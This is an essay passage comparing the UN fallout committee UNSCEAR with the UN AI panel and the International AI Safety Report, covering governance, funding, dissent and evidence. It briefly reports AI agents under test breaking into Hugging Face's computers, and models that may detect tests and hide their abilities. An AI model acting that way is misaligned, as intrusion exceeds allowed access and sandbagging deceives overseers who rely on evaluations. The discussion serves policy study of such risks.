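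Doses have fallen since. UNSCEAR estimates that the yearly dose in the Fukushima municipalities that were never evacuated is now at most 0.3 millisieverts, a tenth of the average dose from natural sources. In some places around Chernobyl, the yearly dose still reaches a few millisieverts.

Japan's government commended the Committee's "independent and evidence-based" work in *Statement by Mr. IRIYA Takayuki, Minister, Permanent Mission of Japan* (Iriya, 2025). But Japan has an obvious interest in the Committee's findings and also sends a delegation to the Committee.

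The historians Boudia and Herran make a more general version of this objection, treating radiation protection as something that governments negotiated, with the nuclear states in the strongest position. Much of the structure they describe remains. Governments still appoint the delegates and supply most of the data, and some of the people who review the science also help recommend limits. ICRP's *Chair Werner Rühm Attends World Health Assembly to Support Resolution* (2026) describes the ICRP chair promoting a World Health Organization resolution on radiation, and Rühm is also listed among the German delegates who worked on UNSCEAR's 2024 reports.

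Lipsztein answered in 2002 that the Committee was "just scientific, not political", and that scientists did not find its conclusions controversial even when politicians disliked them. This answer has some merit. There are a limited number of specialists in radiation risk, and a committee that excluded everyone with another role would lose many of the best. Outsiders can also check the Committee's conclusions against the published studies it cites, which they could not do with the secret measurements of the 1950s. In 2023, the Committee revised its governing principles and its procedure for preparing reports, according to the UN Information Service.

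Critics have a better argument about what the Committee chooses to study and count than about government interference, since none of them has shown that a government made it change a finding. For decades it focused on world averages and paid little attention to the people who lived beside the test sites. The 2024 report includes them, with updated estimates for the Marshall Islands, French Polynesia, New Mexico and the Semipalatinsk region of Kazakhstan. UNSCEAR judged that many of those people received doses well above natural levels just after the tests, and that doses there are now generally much lower than natural ones.

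Some members are uneasy too. At the June 2025 session, Argentina's delegate, with a group of nine member countries, asked the Committee to put its future performance and scientific standards on the agenda. ENULA's *La ARN participó de la 72 sesión anual del UNSCEAR* (2025) connects the request with a change in the Committee's arrangements with UNEP. At the same session, the Committee reviewed major studies of radiation and cancer and of radiation and the circulatory system, and their conclusions were to go to the General Assembly.

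### Washington and the straight line

The most serious recent challenge is to the linear no-threshold assumption, and it comes from the US government, which proposed the Committee. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, to reconsider its reliance on the assumption and on the rule derived from it, that operators should keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. In the order he called both flawed and told the regulator to consider fixed limits instead.

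The physicist Frank von Hippel (2026) thinks the Trump administration's general distrust of regulation has given prominence to hormesis, a fringe theory that low doses of radiation are good for people. In *The Trump administration's reckless attack on radiation protection will have long-term consequences*, he expects the damage to public safety to last. The theory has had a supporter inside UNSCEAR, Jaworowski, who predicted in 2003 that the whole system of protection would collapse because, in his view, it was enormously costly and rested on a discredited assumption. He cited black rats in Kerala, India, which had lived with very high natural radiation for 800 to 1,000 generations without visible harm. But a rat population can thrive even if a few more of its members die of cancer, so this is weak evidence about small risks to people.

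Studies of nuclear workers are more useful because the workers received small doses over many years. In 2023 David Richardson and colleagues reported on about 310,000 of them in France, Britain and the United States. The death rate from solid cancers rose by about 52 percent per gray. The slope may have been steeper at doses below a tenth of a gray, though the estimate there was less certain. These findings make a threshold near a tenth of a gray unlikely. They also count against the hope Rolf Sievert expressed in 1958 that slow exposure would prove much less harmful than fast exposure.

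An American study of a million workers and veterans may add to this. *US Million Person Study on low dose rate exposures to radiation* (2026), an article by Fairlie on the campaigning website nuclear-news, presents the study's preliminary findings as a direct reply to the president. The article also concedes that nobody has yet published overall risk estimates from the study in the United States, so it is too early to rely on the findings.

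UNSCEAR has not moved towards the American position. In its 2020/2021 report it found good justification for continuing to use a model without a threshold, because radiation can cause mutations and mutations contribute to cancer. In May 2024 it noted that the scientific basis it had provided for international safety standards "remained valid". Opponents of the model can also quote the Committee, because it has advised against using very low doses to predict numbers of victims. This advice is compatible with using the model, since a regulator can assume that small doses do some harm, and set limits accordingly, without claiming to know how many people they will kill. That distinction is easily lost in political argument, and UNSCEAR cannot force governments to accept it.

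### A new panel on nuclear war

Governments still turn to bodies like UNSCEAR when they want an agreed account of a nuclear danger. In July 2025 the UN appointed a separate scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, due to report to the General Assembly in 2027. The last comparable UN study dates from 1988, according to Inter Press Service's *A High-Level Panel of Scientists to Review Deadly Threats from Nuclear Weapons* (2025). Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) describes the panel's consultation with governments and scientists in New York in April 2026.

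The General Assembly created the new panel in 2024, and the Secretary-General chose its 21 members as individuals, whereas governments choose the scientists on UNSCEAR. The United States and Britain sponsored UNSCEAR's creation in 1955 and the Soviet Union voted for it, but three nuclear powers, Britain, France and Russia, voted against the new panel.

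## What does the fallout committee suggest for international reports on AI risk?

There are two main attempts to give governments an agreed account of what artificial intelligence (AI) can do and what harm it may cause. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI panel), which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. The United States, which had proposed an international study of radiation in 1955, voted in February 2026 against appointing the panel's members. The other is the International AI Safety Report, written by a separate group of experts, which governments commissioned at a summit in Britain in 2023. Like UNSCEAR, both groups review existing science and leave policy to governments.

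### The UN AI panel

The UN General Assembly adopted the panel's founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Assembly asked for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, based on existing research. The panel may also issue thematic briefs when it thinks they are necessary. It presents the yearly report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution set up as a meeting of governments, companies and other groups. The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI.

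The 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, UN staff are ineligible, and candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. According to the UN's *FAQ*, an open call in the autumn of 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Secretary-General António Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General* that two UN agencies and the UN's digital office had reviewed the candidates. He sent the Assembly a list of 40.

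The Assembly appointed all 40 panel members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the UN's account. Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Newsday reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China. The American delegate called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. The Inquirer quoted Lauren Lovelace, of the American mission, as saying that the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. Ukraine objected to Russia's nominee, citing reported links to Russian state institutions. Two Americans and two Chinese sit on the panel.

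The members first met on 3 March and elected two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. They held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online, and released a preliminary report on 1 July. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the UN (2026) announcement. UNSCEAR's scientists took more than two years to produce their first full report.

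The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes a technology that over a billion people use every week and a handful of companies control. It says that AI is speeding up drug design and helping radiologists find breast cancer earlier, and that criminals are using it in cyberattacks. It finds that nobody has a reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Its summary warns that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks might lead to catastrophe, but gives no probability. The report also lists questions that science can't yet answer, including whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies and how much it adds to the danger of a deliberate pandemic.

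The members thought governments faced an "evidence dilemma", because by the time good evidence exists it may be too late to act. UNSCEAR had described a similar problem in 1958, when it warned that radioactivity might do appreciable damage before anyone identified the cause.

The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September. It covered an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI had been testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI agents are systems that plan and act with little supervision. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN's press release on the brief, gives the panel's main conclusion, that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could keep more capable agents under control. UNSCEAR never reported on a single event so quickly. After Chernobyl, it took two years to estimate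 the collective dose.

### The International AI Safety Report

The other assessment is narrower and covers the capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI. The latest edition came out in February 2026. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), more than 100 experts contributed to it. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, each nominated an adviser. The experts had full discretion over the content. Bengio chairs this report too, and it lists Britain's AI Security Institute as its secretariat.

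The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition of the international AI safety report. The chair has the final say on the scope, the writers and the wording. Because the field moves so fast, the writers may use sources that haven't been peer reviewed if the quality is high. They must also stay neutral on policy. They have kept to that rule, since the Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) confirms that the latest edition makes no specific policy recommendations.

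### Where governments come in

People who write about the UN AI panel usually compare it with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has reviewed climate science for governments since 1988. Governments help define the IPCC's questions, comment on drafts and approve each line of the summary for policymakers. Scientists write the full reports, which are much longer.

| | UNSCEAR | IPCC | UN AI panel | International AI Safety Report |
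|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the people | Each member government chooses its own scientists | Governments nominate experts | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The chair picks the writers, and governments nominate advisers |
| Who approves the text | The scientists whom governments sent | Governments, for the summary | The panel | The chair |
| Who supplies the evidence | Governments, plus published studies | Published studies | Published studies, many of them by AI developers | Published studies, some without peer review |
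| How it records dissent | Footnotes with the defeated texts and the votes (1958) | Records differing views on request | A notice that members need not endorse every point | Footnotes or an appendix, if advisers want them |
| How often it reports | Major reports every few years | Every six or seven years | Every year, plus briefs | About once a year |
| May it recommend policy? | No, only research and ways of measuring | No | No | No |

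The entries for the four bodies are almost the same in the last row but very different in the rows above. Governments influence UNSCEAR at the start by choosing its scientists. With the IPCC, they also approve the summary at the end. They have little formal say in the UN AI panel's work after appointing its members.

Governments disputed that choice. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* recounts the negotiations from the side of Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI. The developing countries wanted governments to have some guidance over the panel's administration and a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. In 1955 the United States and Britain had taken nearly the opposite position, insisting that UNSCEAR was a governmental body, while India wanted a larger role for the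 Secretary-General. Governments in 2025 could not agree on detailed rules of procedure either, so they left the panel to write its own.

### The case for UNSCEAR as a template

In a United Nations University policy brief, *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) call UNSCEAR a foundational template for later scientific bodies. They think its authority has lasted because the General Assembly created it directly, the regular UN budget pays for it, and it leaves setting standards to other bodies such as the IAEA. They see the IPCC as building on this model and welcome the decision to use independent experts for AI. They admit that wealthy countries dominated UNSCEAR and that it responds slowly to new problems.

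Velasco heads AI policy at the UN office that co-ordinates the panel's secretariat, and so has an interest in a reassuring precedent. The brief also incorrectly states that the UN announced the panel's members in 2025.

The argument about money is the weakest. Despite its regular budget, UNSCEAR cancelled a session in 2002 and ran short of money again in 2024. The AI panel's funding is less secure. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources" and invited governments, companies and foundations to contribute. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, paid for or otherwise supported the preliminary report. UNSCEAR could postpone an evaluation for several years when money ran out because radiation would be much the same when it resumed, but an AI panel that missed two years would have to start again because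 AI would have changed.

Gifts also raise questions about influence. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in July that the panel had published no amounts or conditions for its gifts and no declarations of its members' interests. The European Medicines Agency puts individual declarations in a public database, and they want the panel to publish declarations in the same way. They contrast this with the IPCC, where a standing committee reviews declarations in confidence. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reported in September that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, though such ties do not show that anyone changed a finding.

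### Avoiding policy and avoiding politics

Velasco and colleagues also argue that separating scientific assessment from regulation makes a body more credible, because it shields the experts from political pressure. UNSCEAR's history supports part of this, since its narrow mandate let scientists from hostile governments adopt a common text. But the mandate did not keep the 1958 report out of politics. The scientists had to vote on two statements about bomb tests, and by December the American and Soviet delegates were using the report for opposite purposes. These events suggest that a ban on recommendations protects scientists better than it protects their report from political use, though Velasco and colleagues do not draw this conclusion.

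Scientists who cannot recommend a step can still describe it as beneficial, as UNSCEAR did with an end to radioactive contamination. The AI panel has begun to do the same. Its preliminary report called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. It also said that a Global Fund on AI, which Guterres had proposed, might help countries that could not develop AI alone. Neither statement is a recommendation, but both favour the UN, which set up the panel, and a government that already suspects the UN of overreach is likely to notice.

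In February, before the panel had met, the United States delegate urged the UN not to "attempt to regulate or stifle" important technologies, although the panel had no power to regulate anything.

Experts who take sides on policy can lose governments' support entirely. Velasco and colleagues cite an international assessment of agriculture, to which more than 400 experts contributed between 2005 and 2008. The experts advocated farming methods based on ecology and criticised industrial agriculture, and the United States, Canada and Australia rejected the final text. All three have large agricultural industries and might have disliked a more neutral text too, but one that only described the evidence would have been harder for them to reject.

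### Old facts with new signatures

The American ambassador Henry Cabot Lodge expected known facts about radiation to carry more authority under the UN's name, and the debates of 1958 proved him right. The AI panel also works with known facts, since its job is to synthesise existing research, and its main contribution is to show who agrees on them. American, Chinese and Russian members all put their names to a report stating that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions.

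Their signatures have less official weight than those of 1958. Governments had chosen UNSCEAR's scientists, so the State Department could hardly disown a report that the American representative had voted to adopt. The AI panel's members speak only for themselves, as they explain in a disclaimer. The US government can fairly answer that it opposed the panel and that the two Americans on it do not represent their country. The effect Lodge described may therefore be strongest in countries without much AI research of their own, since delegates from such countries also made the most use of UNSCEAR's report. This is an inference from the earlier debates, and the panel is too new for anyone to have tested it.

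Two reports can also look more independent than they are. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. The panel cites the Safety Report for several of its central points, including the evidence dilemma and the warning that assurances of safety depend largely on developers' goodwill. When both reports contain the same warning, it may come from the same studies, just as UNSCEAR and the US National Academy of Sciences both relied on American measurements of fallout.

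The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) goes further and calls global technical consensus a prerequisite for any global commitment on AI. The test ban only partly supports this. By 1963 governments broadly accepted that fallout was harmful, and that probably helped them reach a treaty. But they never agreed on how to detect underground tests, so the treaty left those out. Governments may similarly be able to act on some parts of AI policy before their experts agree about the rest.

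### Footnotes, votes and rival estimates

UNSCEAR printed the defeated texts and the votes in footnotes, and every member could then adopt the report as a whole. Similarly, the British rules for the Safety Report let the chair decide when the advisers cannot agree, and those who still disagree may have their views included in a footnote or an appendix. The UN AI panel published only a general notice that its text represented "a broad consensus" and that it did not expect any member to endorse every point, so outsiders cannot tell which points some members doubted, or how many doubted them.

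Tucker and colleagues object that the panel smoothed over disagreements it had a mandate to document. They want it to publish a rule for what counts as consensus and to explain how it treats minority positions. Dignum, one of the co-authors, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so at least one of the critics supported the idea. On the day the panel's members were appointed, Britain's delegate had likewise urged them to agree on how to manage differences of opinion and to publish the procedure.

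The 1958 record suggests a refinement that none of these critics draws from it, which is to publish separate estimates when experts disagree on a scientific question. UNSCEAR used footnotes to record a disagreement about what to conclude from the science. For the scientific disagreement about thresholds, the accompanying paper gave two estimates of the harm, one with a threshold and one without. This second method would be more useful for most questions about AI. A government can learn more from two estimates with their assumptions than from a footnote recording that six of 40 experts disagree, because the estimates let it see what the experts disagree about and whether the difference would change its decision.

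The panel has already done a little of this. It cited an American study that found a relative fall of about 15 percent in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data that showed almost no effect. It took the contrast as evidence that national institutions shape the outcome. Differences in the studies' methods or in the workers they covered could also explain the contrast, and estimating the effect on jobs under each explanation would show how much the estimate depends on which one is right.

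Named dissent could also be riskier for the AI panel's members than it was for UNSCEAR's. Soviet and Indian scientists voted in 1958 as representatives, and the footnote showed their governments that they had presented the official position. By Oweke's count, four of the AI panel's members have their main jobs at large American technology firms, and others live under governments that punish dissent. Some of them might speak more freely if the panel published the number of dissenters and their reasons without naming them.

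### Should governments approve the text?

The strongest argument for involving governments more closely is that they ignore experts to whom they have no connection. Oweke thinks complete isolation can make scientific findings irrelevant to policymakers, but that too much involvement can destroy the findings' credibility. Before the Assembly settled the panel's design, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a plan that leaned towards involvement. According to the Initiative's summary, a committee of experts would draft the yearly report. To encourage "political buy-in", a separate Advisory Council could then add dissenting footnotes, change the wording by a two-thirds majority and approve the final text. The Initiative accepted that this differed from the IPCC's practice, but thought it might suit a panel covering so many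 subjects.

UNSCEAR offers some support for this plan, because American officials took the 1958 report seriously partly because an American had helped write it. But it also shows the risk of a two-thirds rule, under which ten of the fifteen members could have removed the sentence about ending contamination over the objections of the other five. Ten members might not have wanted to, but Britain and its allies would have had a reason to try. A minority had more protection because the committee needed a text that almost everyone could accept.

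Government approval also takes time. Oweke reports that the IPCC's approval sessions have become more difficult as climate change has become more political, and Tucker and colleagues consider line-by-line approval the worst problem for the IPCC's independence. A panel that reports every year could spend much of each year negotiating. Approval might not have won over the United States either, because Lovelace's complaint was that authoritarian governments might influence the panel.

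Developing countries have a better case for helping to choose the questions. In 1955 the Assembly told UNSCEAR what to summarise and by when, and left the answers to the scientists. Governments could do the same for AI without editing the text, and the panel has already offered to take on tasks that member states set. Tucker and colleagues complain that the panel gave frontier AI and catastrophic risk more space than the everyday harms of existing systems, without explaining why. If governments made requests, the members would still have their own preferences, but their choice of topics could be judged against what governments had asked for.

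### Who holds the evidence

The United States supplied about a fifth of the papers UNSCEAR received and helped other countries produce many of the rest. AI developers control the evidence about their own systems more tightly. Private firms produced 91 percent of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the UN panel. The panel found that the companies largely design the safety tests for their own products, and that government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Tucker and colleagues add that the panel itself relied heavily on evidence from developers without explaining how it corrected for the source.

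Fallout was easier to check than AI because it reached the people who wanted to measure it. Japanese scientists could test rice, and Minnesota residents could have their milk analysed. Outsiders can similarly examine an AI model once a company releases it, especially if the company publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. But they cannot examine a model that exists only on the company's own computers.

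For example, the independent AI evaluator METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026 and found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to a press account in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), METR thought the likely cause was Anthropic's extensive use of AI in its own research. But Anthropic redacted much of the key evidence from the published assessment.

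A company can have good reasons to withhold such evidence. Publishing it might increase the danger METR was studying if rivals could use it to build more capable systems sooner. The AEC could make a similar argument in the 1950s, because fallout samples contained clues to a bomb's design. In both cases, everyone else has to trust the few people who saw the evidence. UNSCEAR's members rejected this among themselves in 1956, when they agreed that every country should receive everything the Committee received.

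As a compromise, a few members of an AI assessment body could read the unredacted evidence and report whether the published conclusions follow from it. This is an inference from UNSCEAR's history, not a proposal from METR or the UN. The UN's AI panel has no power to demand such access. In 1955 the General Assembly called on "all concerned" to share their studies and data with UNSCEAR. In its resolution on the AI panel, it invited companies to contribute money but did not ask them for data.

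Accurate measurements can still mislead if they leave people out, as milk surveys left out people who lived on rice. AI research can leave people out by language. The panel reports that most evidence on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking settings, and that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text, a danger that even an accurate test in English could miss. In Tigrinya, which between 7 and 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

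### No strontium unit for AI

Scientists in 1958 disagreed about the effects of fallout, but they could all measure it. Strontium-90 in bone had a unit that any equipped laboratory could check against a standard sample, so the experts could multiply a dose by a population and a risk. AI has no agreed equivalent of a dose, because researchers can measure the computing power used to train a model, its exam score or the length of the tasks it completes, but none of these measures exposure to harm. The UN panel also has to cover forged pornographic videos, lost jobs and engineered viruses, which have no common unit.

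Measurements of AI are also less dependable than measurements of fallout. The panel explains that a model may have memorised the answers to a public test, and that scores on many tests are now too high to separate a good model from a better one. Some models may detect when they are being tested and could then hide what they can do, a problem that does not arise with strontium-90, because measuring it does not change its rate of decay.

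AI also changes faster. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. UNSCEAR had about 31 months to produce its first report. If that rate held, those tasks would become 20 to 200 times as long in 31 months, and three to eight times as long in one year. The panel also reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many subjects, rose from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months. Yearly reports and shorter briefs are a sensible response, although Oweke warns that the briefs receive less scientific scrutiny.

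In 1958, scientists could reason from real cases of leukaemia among the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, although the survivors' doses were far higher than those from fallout. Some harms from AI already have victims, including women in forged sexual images. For a severe loss of human control, there are no victims to study, only laboratory experiments and incidents like the one at Hugging Face. In its September brief, the panel did not predict such an outcome, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that the systems would stay controllable. UNSCEAR was similarly careful in 1958, although it had estimates of the possible harm.

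Fallout also had an obvious remedy, because three governments made nearly all of it and it would stop if they stopped testing in the open air. The most capable AI models have almost as few makers, since companies in the United States and China develop nearly all of them. But anyone who uses a model can cause harm, and a developer cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded. If governments ended the risk by stopping AI altogether, they would also give up its benefits. The UN panel compares AI's breadth to that of electricity and the steam engine. This breadth is the most serious objection to nuclear analogies, which can lead people to treat a technology with many ordinary uses as if it were a bomb.

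Medical X-rays are a closer match for AI. Like AI, they came from many places and did much good, and UNSCEAR asked only that doctors avoid unnecessary exposure. It influenced their use slowly and indirectly, through the ICRP's recommended limits, international standards and national laws. AI has few comparable limits, standards or laws. The panel found more than 40 types of rules and voluntary commitments, mostly set at individual companies, and little evidence on whether they work. Even a good yearly assessment would have no single body that sets standards to receive its findings.

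The mandates also differ on weapons. Britain wanted to keep military uses of atomic energy out of the discussion in 1955, but UNSCEAR could measure the radioactive material that military tests released. The Assembly barred the AI panel from covering military AI altogether. If the Assembly had applied the same limit to radiation, UNSCEAR would have studied X-rays and reactors but not the fallout that led governments to create it.

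Finally, the 1963 treaty needed no inspections, because other countries could detect atmospheric tests from outside. Training a powerful AI model leaves no comparable trace, since an observer can see a large data centre from above but not what its chips are computing. Even if scientists agreed on which systems were too dangerous to build, governments that wanted to limit them would face a problem closer to verifying a ban on underground tests, which the treaty left unsolved.
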